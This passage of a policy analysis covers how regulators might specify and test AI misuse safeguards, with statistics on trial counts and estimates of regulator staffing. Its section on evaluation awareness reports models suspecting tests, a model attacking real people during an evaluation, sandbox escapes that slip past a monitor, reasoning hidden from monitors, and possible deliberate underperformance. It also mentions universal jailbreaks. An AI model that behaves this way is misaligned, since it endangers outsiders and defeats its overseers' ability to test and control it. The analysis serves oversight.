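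But a bad classifier satisfies such a rule just as well as a good one. Naming one safeguard also gives developers less reason to look for a better one. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide that the U.S. AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) published through NIST, lists several alternatives to classifiers, such as removing dangerous biological data from the training material or limiting the riskiest functions to trusted users. And a classifier that runs alongside a model offers no protection once the developer has published the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without it.

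A regulator can set the required result, such as the maximum share of harmful requests that may get a usable answer, and let developers decide how to achieve it. A company that finds a cheaper or stronger method may then use it without asking permission. Some opponents of central regulation also like this form. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, rejects a single government regulator for frontier AI. For rules on how businesses use AI, however, he prefers quantitative, objective standards to more paperwork, which he says avoids the question of what responsible deployment looks like.

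A numerical result is only as reliable as the test that produced it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledged that few techniques exist for judging whether safeguards are adequate under real-world conditions. It also called the safeguards brittle, since a model that refuses a harmful request will often comply when someone rephrases it. A developer could tune its filters to the official test and do much worse on requests the test leaves out.

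The last option is to prescribe a process in which the developer must identify likely attackers, choose safeguards, test them, record the results and repeat all this at set times. Most of the EU code's measures take this form. It suits a young science because the regulator need not know which safeguards are best, and it covers dangers that nobody foresaw when the rule was written. Nguyen, Tabassi (formerly NIST's chief AI adviser) and Duffy favour it for now in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They argue that a certificate for one model on one date soon means little because models change between measurements, and that a standards body should certify processes and continuous monitoring.

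But a developer can follow a careful process and still choose a weak filter. The regulator could then punish a missing document more easily than a dangerous product, and developers could again comply without adequate safeguards.

Regulators should therefore choose the type of requirement based on what can be measured. For containing agents, they can require a specific safeguard, because isolation is easy to check and measuring escapes would mean waiting for them to happen. Harmful manipulation probably has to stay under process rules until better tests exist. For biological misuse, testers can count how often a filter fails, so a regulator can set a required result and use process duties to keep it up to date.

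### What AISI and NIST have already drafted

A usable requirement must specify what triggers the duty, how well the safeguard must perform, how to test it, what evidence the developer files and what happens after a failure. Leaving one out can make the others ineffective. OpenAI and the Midas Project could argue over GPT-5.3-Codex because the trigger in OpenAI's framework was unclear. The July text of the FRONTIER Act is weakest on what happens after a failure.

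Public bodies have already drafted a good deal of this. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards.
3. Collect evidence that they work, with outside parties either gathering it or assessing it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, since people keep finding new ways round safeguards.
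5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

The second step distinguishes three types of safeguard: those that stop users from getting harmful answers, those that keep dangerous users off the system, such as account bans, and those that keep the first two working over time. Theft of the model is outside the scope. UK AISI published a template of questions for developers with the full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* then added an example safety case, which shows regulators the kind of evidence they might ask for.

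The American draft is more detailed about testing. It recommends red teams, groups of testers who play the attacker, and lists the conditions that make their results credible. The team should have the right expertise, independence from the developer and an incentive to succeed. It should know at least as much about the safeguards as a real attacker would. If it has less time or money, the developer should make its task easier to compensate. Developers should also consider waiving terms of service that would expose the testers to legal action.

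The draft's appendix on chemical and biological misuse gives three examples of non-government attackers: an organised violent group with some funding, a person with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. It also recommends safe proxy tasks, such as working with a harmless virus that requires similar techniques to a dangerous one. In what the draft calls uplift studies, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

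| Part of the requirement | UK AISI | U.S. AI Safety Institute | What a regulator would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer names the misuse and the attackers it has in mind | The developer writes profiles of likely attackers before training | The test result that makes safeguards compulsory |
| Required performance | The developer's own requirement | Risk within the developer's own tolerance, with an optional safety margin | A pass mark |
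| Test method | Red-teaming, existing datasets, automated attacks | Red teams with realistic skills, time and information | Numbers of trials, hours and teams |
| Evidence | A written justification, ideally with outside review | Records of each test and of the basis for release | A recipient with power to reject it |
| Response to failure | Regular reassessment | A changed or delayed release, and a plan for incidents | Deadlines, and somebody who can order a repair |

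The right-hand column contains most of the decisions that companies would dispute. Both documents are voluntary, and both let the developer judge whether its safeguards are good enough. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) put risk thresholds first among its five proposed changes to the American guide.

AISI published its principles before it changed its name in February 2025, and said it expected to update them as the field advanced. The American guide is a second draft. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* gives 15 March 2025 as the closing date for comments. A year later, an update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) still called the guide a draft, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version since.

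### A worked example

A regulator could turn "adequate safeguards against biological misuse" into something like the following text. The figures are illustrative.

1. This rule covers a frontier model unless its developer shows that, with all safeguards switched off, the model gives people without specialist training no meaningful help with the regulator's proxy tasks, compared with the tools they already have.
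2. Before offering a covered model to the public, the developer must show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the harmful requests in the regulator's test get a usable answer. In addition, three expert teams must each spend 40 hours looking for a general way round the safeguards, and none may find one.
3. An approved tester must run both tests on the version that the public will use, with requests that the developer has not seen. The developer must arrange new tests every six months, and after any change that could weaken the safeguards.
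4. The developer must file every result, including those of failed and abandoned tests, together with the version number, the teams' expertise and access, and the share of legitimate biology questions that the safeguards block.
5. A developer whose model fails may offer it only to vetted users until it passes a new test. If someone finds a general way round the safeguards after release, the developer must tell the regulator within 72 hours, and must close the gap or switch off the affected function within seven days.

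The rule's first paragraph puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a company with unclear biological test results would have to meet the rest of the rule. The developer of a weak model could show at little cost that it is exempt, because the American draft suggests starting with inexpensive automated tests and paying for more precise ones only if the first results are worrying or inconclusive.

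The last item in the fourth paragraph is needed because a filter that blocked all biology questions would pass every test in the second paragraph. A regulator that doesn't know how many students and vaccine researchers a filter blocks will tend to underestimate how much a stricter rule would hinder legitimate users.

The 40-hour figure would probably be the most disputed part of the draft rule. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that AISI had found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested. Between model generations, the time its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method for defeating a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold improvement. A model that held out for several hours would be a clear advance but would still fail the draft rule. The regulator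 would have to choose between a figure that the best developers can already reach and one that would keep every such model from the general public until safeguards improve. Testing can show what each figure would mean in practice, but the choice depends on how much risk the public should accept.

### How many trials are enough

The 1% limit and the 95% confidence level in the draft together determine how many requests the tester must try. Suppose the safeguards fail with probability p on each request, and that the requests are independent of each other. The chance of getting through n requests without a single failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

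p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a safeguard has no failures in 299 test requests, testers can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 requests without a failure. The upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of requests, so lowering it tenfold takes about ten times as many requests. The extra testing is affordable when software sends the requests, but expensive when a biologist has to read every answer.

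Good safeguards can easily fail a test that allows no failures. A filter with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 299 requests without a failure only about 22% of the time. The regulator could instead allow one failure in 473 requests, which gives the same confidence, but it must fix the number before testing starts. A filter that fails exactly 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-request test by luck, and a developer that could quietly repeat the test 14 times would have a slightly better than even chance of passing at least once. The draft therefore requires developers to file failed and abandoned tests.

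Even a true rate of 1% may protect the public less than it appears to. Someone with the same 1% chance on every attempt would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. The figure therefore means little unless the developer also notices repeated attempts and closes the account.

Real attackers undermine the calculation more seriously, because they learn. The formula assumes that the failure rate stays the same across attempts and that the test requests resemble the ones the model will receive in use. An attacker who gets a refusal changes the wording, watches what the filter lets through and builds on it. Once the attacker finds a universal jailbreak, the failure rate on their later requests may jump from below 1% to nearly 100%, and other people can copy the method. A filter could therefore block all 299 test requests and be useless within days, even if the arithmetic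 was correct.

One response is to count attackers instead of requests. Each trial is then a whole campaign by a skilled team that can adapt freely, which is much closer to the real threat. But skilled teams are scarce, and a test with only a few of them provides weak evidence. If ten independent teams all fail, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 26% on the share of such teams that would succeed. With the three teams in the draft rule, the bound is 63%.

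In the draft rule, the 299 requests show whether a filter reliably blocks ordinary misuse and allow a fair comparison between developers. The expert teams look for a single serious weakness that a count would miss, and the value of their work depends more on their skill and access than on any confidence level. Neither test can show that a later attacker will fail, so the rule also needs the six-monthly tests and the duty to repair. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft recommends a standing programme of rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses, so that people would keep looking for them between official tests.

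### When the model suspects a test

Rules based on observed behaviour face a further problem when the model can suspect that it is being observed. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

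The 96% figure measures how often the model considered the possibility, not how often it believed it or behaved better as a result. Anthropic's own tests come closer to measuring that. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5's scored high on a measure of whether the model treats a situation as a test and lets that influence a substantive choice. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

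According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but they disagree on whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests. If a rule required only good behaviour in a test, a model could pass for either reason.

When a model suspects it is being tested for biological misuse, the effect on the results depends on the safeguard. A separate classifier works the same way whether or not the main model suspects a test, so a count of the classifier's failures remains mostly informative. Results for refusal training are less reliable, because the main model itself decides whether to answer and might refuse more often when it suspects a test. A regulator should therefore ask for results for the classifier alone as well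 as for the whole system.

Rules on loss of control are harder to test because they try to measure the model's own conduct. A limit such as "the model attempts to leave its test environment in fewer than 1% of runs" would be easy to write, and 299 clean runs would seem to prove that the model meets it. But if the model behaved well because it suspected a test, those runs would provide little evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

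In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a failure, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They examined an incident in July in which Mythos 5, during an AISI cyber evaluation, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When they recreated the situation in simulation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the evaluation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

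By the same logic, a rule should require action when a model fails a behavioural test, even if the developer argues that the model thought the situation was artificial. It should never let a developer remove other protections solely because the model passed. The regulator could also require developers to measure how much the model's behaviour changes when it has more or less reason to suspect a test, and to report the result alongside the pass rate.

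It is safer to rely less on the model's good conduct and more on barriers around it, such as isolated networks and limited permissions. Testers can tell a model to try to get past such a barrier and see whether it holds. AISI tested simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a model can reach, along with a monitor that saw the model's actions but not its reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version tested lacked the model's usual safeguards. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. A regulator could use results like these to set a pass mark for a barrier, but it would have to check that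 the model was really trying, because a model that deliberately failed would make a weak barrier look strong.

### The objection that public rules go out of date

Ball argues against a central regulator partly because AI changes quickly. He says that as the frontier moves, a technical threshold aimed at the largest companies will soon cover smaller ones that may be unable to comply. A threshold can also miss frontier models. The first reasoning models, which developers built by giving existing models a large amount of further training, were plainly at the frontier, but many earlier thresholds would not have covered them. Ball adds that developers now change a model's weights almost weekly, which makes "the model" awkward to regulate.

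He also doubts that government agencies would keep up, because they adopt new technology slowly and supervising AI will require advanced AI. He proposes instead that the government authorise and oversee competing private bodies. Developers who chose to join one and met its standards would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

The history of the American misuse guide supports him. The first draft appeared in July 2024 and the second in January 2025, and the text was still a draft more than a year later, even though it is voluntary and needed no vote in Congress. A binding rule with a pass mark could easily take longer.

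Better drafting can address the part of the objection that concerns how legislators write triggers. The rule in the worked example depends on whether a frontier model helps untrained people with dangerous tasks. It would cover a reasoning model that gave such help, however its developer had trained it, provided the wider law counted it as a frontier model. Ball's own answer is to regulate the company and everything it develops, which a legislature could combine with a test of what each model can do.

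Ball accepts that private bodies governing AI, like public ones, would face fast-changing technology and questions that have no good answers yet. A private certifier might replace an outdated biological test within a month, but its knowledge of what to put in the new one would be as incomplete as a regulator's. Under his scheme, a developer could also decline to join, which would leave the public with no minimum protection from that company.

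A legislature can put the lasting parts of a rule in the statute and leave the rest to documents that are easier to change. For biological misuse, the statute would contain the duty and the power to enforce it, regulations would contain the 1% limit and the 40 hours, and guidance would describe the test requests and the teams' qualifications. The regulator could then quickly replace a leaked set of requests without amending the statute.

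This is the best reply to Ball, but it gives officials more power than it seems to. If new test requests are harder, a filter that used to fail 0.5% of the time might fail 3%, and so be lawful in spring but unlawful in summer under the same limit. Developers should therefore get notice and a chance to comment, except when an attack is already spreading.

ARI would make its regulator revise standards on a fixed cycle. A deadline prevents neglect, but the technology may not change on the same schedule. If a regulator had based its minimum required resistance on the older of the two model generations that AISI compared, that minimum would have been about 40 times too low one generation later. Regulators also need reasons to review early, such as a published jailbreak that works on several companies' models, a new training method or a serious incident. Nguyen and colleagues would have a standards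 body's charter require it to revise its methods regularly, and would have the body state plainly that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence.

Expiry dates force officials to defend a rule again, which is useful when the first version was partly a guess. But a deadlocked legislature could let the protection lapse just as models become more capable. It would be safer to let the test expire and keep the duty. For example, after 12 months a developer could no longer rely on having passed an old biological test, but would still have to keep failures below 1% and prove it with a current test. If the regulator had not produced a new test by then, the developer could propose its own for approval. This would put pressure on the regulator to update the test on time without removing public protection if it was late.

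ARI's ban on shrinking the safety margin leaves the regulator free to change individual requirements. A stricter rule, under which the regulator could tighten requirements but never loosen them, would make mistakes hard to correct. Suppose the 1% limit forced filters to block a large part of ordinary medical research while hardly hindering real attackers. Under the stricter rule, the regulator could not relax the limit. ARI's version is therefore better, but it needs a way to compare safety margins when a test changes. The regulator could run the old and new tests on the same models for one cycle before dropping the old one. This would give both sides the same evidence about whether protection had fallen, though it would not settle every argument.

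A rule that requires a poor safeguard can be worse than one that is too lenient. Developers can exceed a low minimum, but a requirement to use a particular method takes money and engineers away from better ones. Such a requirement also pushes every company towards the same defence, so an attacker who defeats it at one company may be able to use the same attack everywhere.

A rule that requires developers to monitor a model's written reasoning could become outdated. In 2025 a regulator might sensibly have adopted such a rule, requiring a second AI system to read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. According to 凤凰网, AISI has since found that GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for the models it had tested before was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at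 leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that takes long reasoning or is hard to hide, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. A developer bound by the 2025 rule would have to keep paying for a safeguard that catches less misbehaviour each year, and could cite it as proof of compliance.

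A rule that names a safeguard should let a developer substitute another that does at least as well in the same test. The developer should have to keep the old safeguard running until it has proved that the substitute meets this standard, since otherwise it could claim equivalence in order to switch to something cheaper but weaker. Where no good test exists, the regulator cannot judge equivalence reliably and should name as few safeguards as possible. It should also have the power to withdraw a requirement quickly if the safeguard turns out to cause harm.

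While a regulator waits for better tests, each developer keeps deciding for itself how much biological risk is acceptable. An imperfect minimum is easier to justify if developers can exceed it or use a different method and the test can be revised, but harder if it would commit them to expensive equipment or a design they cannot easily undo. A biological rule like the worked example could therefore take effect before the science is settled, with its first pass marks labelled provisional. A behavioural limit on loss of control should wait, because the 96% finding leaves too much doubt about what a pass would mean. A requirement to isolate test environments does not need to wait for either rule.

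## Staff, money and technical capacity

A rule like the biological example needs people to run its tests, interpret the results and defend a refusal if the developer objects. CAISI and AISI have testers but no binding powers. The AI Office has binding powers, but fewer than a third of its staff work on the safety of frontier models.

### What the three bodies have

CAISI has the least money. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's funding for the 2026 financial year at about $15 million. Congress supplied $10 million of this, and the rest was half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. The $10 million was a ceiling, since Congress approved "up to" that amount, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence,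 according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), but the proposals discussed here use the old name.

AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The funding ratio implies a budget of just under $90 million for AISI. In August 2025, AISI said it employed about 250 people, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. If AISI is still roughly that size, CAISI has at most about 80 staff.

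In reply to a member of the European Parliament, Virkkunen said the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, and that most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. These are the best figures for the Office, and Pisonero Hernández reports them in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

| | CAISI | AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
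| Budget | About $15 million (financial year 2026) | Just under $90 million, from the ratio to CAISI (mid-2026) | €46.5 million, about $55 million (autumn 2025) |
| Total staff | About 80 at most, from the ratio to AISI (mid-2026) | About 250 (August 2025) | More than 140 (June 2026) |
| Technical staff on frontier models | No reliable figure | About 90 technical staff (August 2025) | Probably most of the 40 or so in the safety unit (June 2026) |
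| Pay | Federal scale, with a top salary of $195,200 unless special rules apply (2025) | Above usual civil-service rates (autumn 2025) | Fixed EU scale, $55,000 to $120,000 in job advertisements (autumn 2025) |
| Output | Tests models but has stopped publishing its research (November 2026) | Weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic list in their reports on new models (mid-2026) | Formal requests for information since August, no reported evaluation of a model (early December 2026) |

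The budget row is only a rough comparison, because neither figure is clearly an annual budget. The European figure comes from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, and Transformer compares it with the £100 million AISI started with.

Some accounts give the AI Office a larger staff. *The Enforcement Desk* (Nair, 2026) puts the total at about 165 after the latest recruitment. That figure seems to add 40 new posts to an older count of 125, which has also appeared on the European Commission's website. Adding them to a count of 140 would give about 180, but the Office has not reached that total yet. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported in July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Politis describes about 40 contract posts that the Commission expects to become available during 2027, split between the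 safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance.

These are probably the same posts, so the Office seems to have begun enforcement with roughly the team it already had. The two units together had 71 people in August. Days before the new powers took effect, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates frontier models had just 36.

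### Why AISI found it easier to hire

The AI Office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser in autumn 2025, more than a year after it opened. Applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024.

Pay was one reason. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but could not compete in AI. Technical staff at the leading companies can easily earn seven figures. EU employees pay little tax, which helps, but rigid pay scales leave managers little room to offer more to a candidate they badly want.

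Hiring also took several months, and some applicants accepted other jobs while they waited. The Commission hires only EU citizens and faces political pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said that the pool of European AI specialists was already very small. Many of them had moved to the United States for the pay or preferred London, Paris and other European AI centres to Brussels.

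AISI avoided most of these obstacles. It could pay more than the civil service usually does, recruit people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs, and skip much of the government's normal procedure. Within three months of opening, it had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier laboratories, according to CFG's *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces*. Its recruits include Geoffrey Irving from DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI.

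Even with a supplement, a civil-service salary is far below seven figures, so pay can't be the main reason researchers joined AISI. Speed and the work itself probably mattered more, since they could study unreleased models without having to enforce anything. At least two AI Office employees moved to AISI in 2025.

The Office has since partly caught up. Its safety unit has attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and AISI, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, is now its chief scientific adviser. But growth in total staff overstates the improvement. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan to hire 53 more people to handle additional duties, including a scheme for companies to try out AI systems under supervision.

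The AI Office inherited the Commission's employment rules and could not change them. A legislature that creates a new body can avoid this by writing a founding statute that lets the body set pay, hire foreign nationals and recruit quickly. If the legislature added these freedoms later, the body would lose candidates in the months when it most needs them.

### How many examiners a regulator needs

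Suppose a regulator wants to examine every new frontier model itself. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If each releases four models a year, and the regulator examines each model in the five risk domains that ARI lists, it has 100 examinations to do. Assume that one examination takes 12 person-weeks, for example three people working for four weeks, and that each person works 44 weeks a year:

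5 × 4 × 5 × 12 ÷ 44 = 27.3

The regulator would need 28 examiners. With eight releases a year from each developer and 18 person-weeks per examination, it would need 82.

The person-week estimates are assumptions and could easily be wrong by half. Developers change their models constantly, so the number of releases to examine depends partly on which changes legally require a new examination. A rule that required a full examination after every minor update would overwhelm either team.

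The calculation also spreads the work evenly over the year, which a fixed testing deadline would make impossible. Suppose the regulator has four weeks to examine each new model, and the developer may release it if the regulator runs late, as OpenAI proposes. In the lower case, one release takes 60 person-weeks across the five domains. The 28 examiners can do 112 person-weeks of work in four weeks if nobody is on leave, so they can examine one release in that time but not quite two.

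If releases come at random times, the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for random events, gives the chance that too many will fall in the same four weeks.

| | Lower case | Higher case |
|---|---|---|
| Releases per developer each year | 4 | 8 |
| Person-weeks per examination | 12 | 18 |
| Examinations a year | 100 | 200 |
| Examiners needed without a deadline | 28 | 82 |
| Releases that this team can finish in the same four weeks | 1 | 3 |
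| Four-week periods with more releases than that | 45% | 37% |
| Examiners needed to bring that share below 10% | 45 | 113 |

A four-week deadline therefore raises the lower estimate by about 60% and the higher one by almost 40%. With a two-week deadline, 28 people could not finish the work on even one release. Real releases tend to bunch together because companies respond to their rivals' models, so the risk of overload is probably higher than the figure in the table.

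Most of this extra cost comes from giving developers automatic permission to release when the regulator misses the deadline. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. Two simultaneous releases would take the 28 examiners about 4.3 weeks, so an extension of two working days would be enough. Three would take 6.4 weeks. A legislature could allow extensions of up to three weeks, which would avoid paying for 17 more examiners and still give developers a firm date.

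Specialisation makes small teams vulnerable to departures. Splitting 28 people evenly across five domains gives fewer than six in each, and a biologist can't stand in for a specialist in cyberattacks. Two resignations could leave the regulator unable to examine one kind of risk properly, however many people it employs overall.

The estimate also excludes the people who design the tests. In IFP's plan for a fully equipped CAISI, developing evaluations and standards costs $24.6 million a year, while running evaluations and monitoring the field costs $13.7 million. If the same ratio applied to staff, 28 examiners would need about 50 people designing tests and standards. IFP expects a finished test to last many years without a major update. That seems optimistic for biology, where most of Anthropic's quick tests are already too easy for its models.

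### The estimate of 160 for Europe

Pour Demain, one of the organisations behind November's open letter, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks have since made the same request in their own letter. Neither account explains how Pour Demain derived the number. It is separate from the AI Office's total planned staff in 2025, which was also about 160.

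By the rough capacity calculation, the Office would need 113 of the 160 staff as examiners if it had to examine every release within four weeks in the higher case. The other 47 would be stretched to design tests, handle legal work and follow up incidents. But the AI Act lets the Office start from the developer's own report and evaluate only some models. For that, 160 staff look adequate and possibly generous, although the compliance unit also has to supervise general-purpose models that are not at the frontier.

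Reaching 160 staff by 2030 seems feasible. If the 71 people now in the two units stay and the Commission fills all 40 new posts, it will have about 111 and need about 50 more. It is less clear how many of them will be able to test a frontier model.

Axel Voss had earlier asked for at least 200 staff in the same two units. An article in European Business Review supported that number by comparing it with the 200 staff Virkkunen had promised for the team enforcing the Digital Services Act. The comparison is a fair political argument, but supervising social media platforms is different work and is little guide to how long it takes to test a model.

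### What the American proposals would pay for

IFP estimates that a technical employee costs the US government about $350,000 a year, including overheads. CAISI's $15 million would therefore pay for about 42 such employees. That is more than the 28 examiners in the lower case, but hiring that many would leave little money for designing tests, classified computing or CAISI's other work, which includes assessing Chinese models.

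The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee took up in June, would authorise $20 million, enough for about 57 technical employees on the same basis. Transformer reported that the bill's supporters wanted more, but a House rule barred them from exceeding the appropriations committee's ceiling. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the money would let CAISI do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better".

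The president's request is higher and would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). IFP puts the request at $27 million, close to the $26 million it thinks a minimal CAISI would need. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). As of June, the House and Senate had not yet agreed on the budget.

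The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million, more than the $84 million that IFP recommends for a fully equipped CAISI. Khan thinks that even with $100 million, the main constraints would be expert staff and secure computing environments. Ordinary computing costs less because running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

IFP's $84 million would cover CAISI's tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan, which do not include writing or enforcing binding rules. The $13.7 million for evaluations and monitoring would pay for about 39 people, fewer than would be needed in the lower staffing case with a four-week deadline. If Congress also wanted CAISI to set safeguard requirements, defend them in court and license auditors, $100 million would be a sensible starting budget.

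An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must still appropriate the money each year. IFP suggests NIST could meanwhile shift some of its laboratory funding, over which it has considerable discretion. But both the president's request and the House version would cut that funding by about 14% from its 2026 level, so other research teams would resist giving up more.

### Does government lack the expertise?

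Khan agrees with opponents of public rules that most of the relevant expertise is inside the laboratories. But the institutes' results strongly suggest that government can find important weaknesses.

AISI found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested. Transformer also notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered. AISI found these in models that the companies' own specialists were preparing for release, so a public team can add to a developer's testing, at least when the developer gives it access.

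The same reports list no findings from CAISI, but this is weak evidence that its staff lack ability. Transformer says they are widely regarded as among the best technical people in Washington, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI had no permanent leader. CAISI may also have had less time with the models or too few people to test them thoroughly.

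There is less evidence about technical capacity in Europe, where the AI Office has not yet reported evaluating a frontier model. According to Uuk's summary of New York Times reporting, the technical knowledge needed for enforcement is still being built. The Office's requests for information show that it can ask relevant questions, but not that it could get past a model's filter on dangerous biological content.

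AISI's record of finding weaknesses is only limited evidence that a regulator could judge whether to approve a filter. A tester needs just one successful attack to find a weakness, but a regulator approving a filter also has to consider attacks nobody has tried. Neither regulators nor developers have an agreed test for loss of control, so regulators' lack of one is a poor argument for leaving the decision to the companies.

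Setting a requirement takes different skills from testing a model. A tester can establish that a skilled team can bypass a biological filter in six hours. Someone else has to judge whether six hours is enough, how much legitimate research a stronger filter would block, and how soon developers could build one. Khan notes that a US agency changing a binding rule must also consult the public and give reasons for each change. This work needs lawyers, economists and people who have regulated other dangerous technologies, along with a few researchers who can tell when a developer's technical objection is false.

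The AI Office has lawyers and has organised the negotiation of a detailed code, but it found frontier researchers hard to recruit. AISI has those researchers but has never had to defend a binding rule. A new regulator could recruit rule-writers more easily than frontier researchers, because many agencies already employ lawyers and economists. The number of rule-writers it needs also depends on how many rules it maintains, and does not double when developers release twice as many models.

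Complaints about a lack of expertise are sometimes about a lack of time. If AISI produced only interim results on two Anthropic models because it had too little time, as Maynard told Narayan, more staff or earlier access would have helped. More time would not help an agency that has no one who can design a biological test. AISI's experience fits ARI's prediction that capacity would run short before competence, while the AI Office in 2025 was closer to a shortage of skill.

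Khan also warns that OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI take on evaluation, standards, the certification of assessors, coordination across government and new research all at once. The science behind each task is immature, and all of them need the same scarce people. Congress could reduce this risk by adding duties one at a time, starting with those for which CAISI already has working tests.

### Ways to add capacity

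Special pay is the simplest remedy and costs little compared with the rest of the scheme. IFP proposes letting CAISI pay senior researchers and team leaders more than $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale. Doubling that salary for 30 of them would add about $6 million a year. This would still be less than the largest industry packages, but AISI has shown that a public body can recruit without matching them. OpenAI's proposed hiring powers, modelled on those for the government's CHIPS semiconductor programme, would bring people in faster, but Khan argues that they would do nothing about the pay gap.

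Secondments work best when they draw on expertise that government already has. Weapons scientists from the Energy Department could help design biological and nuclear tests, although Khan warns that the necessary clearances and data-sharing arrangements do not yet exist in usable form. Temporary jobs for people from frontier developers are riskier, because an examiner who expects to return to a developer next year has a reason to go easy on it. Khan thinks some movement between government and developers is almost unavoidable and calls for recusal rules and cooling-off periods. IFP regards temporary staff as a stopgap that could not sustain even a minimal CAISI.

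Contractors are most useful when the workload peaks, and IFP would set aside a sum equal to 10% of staff and overhead costs for contracts and grants. The AI Office can also draw on its scientific panel of 60 experts. If each gave ten working days a year, the panel would supply 120 person-weeks, enough for ten examinations at 12 person-weeks each. This would help with a few difficult cases, but it is less than three full-time employees would supply. Christoph says the pool of independent evaluators who can assess frontier models is even smaller than the Office's own team. Hiring contractors mostly moves the same people around, and some of them also work for the developers.

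A levy on developers would make the regulator's income less dependent on annual budget fights. If five developers shared IFP's $84 million, each would pay about $17 million. That is about 0.5% of a year's AI development costs for a company that just met the FRONTIER Act's highest spending threshold of $10 billion over three years. The legislature would have to fix the formula, because a regulator that negotiated its income with five companies would soon depend on keeping them content. The levy would also have to start before the testing duties do, because examiners take time to train.

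IFP favours another source of outside money, a foundation through which industry and philanthropists could support NIST's work, including talent programmes. Donations might suit a fellowship scheme, but they would be a bad way to pay the people who evaluate the donors' models, because a company could stop giving after an unwelcome result.

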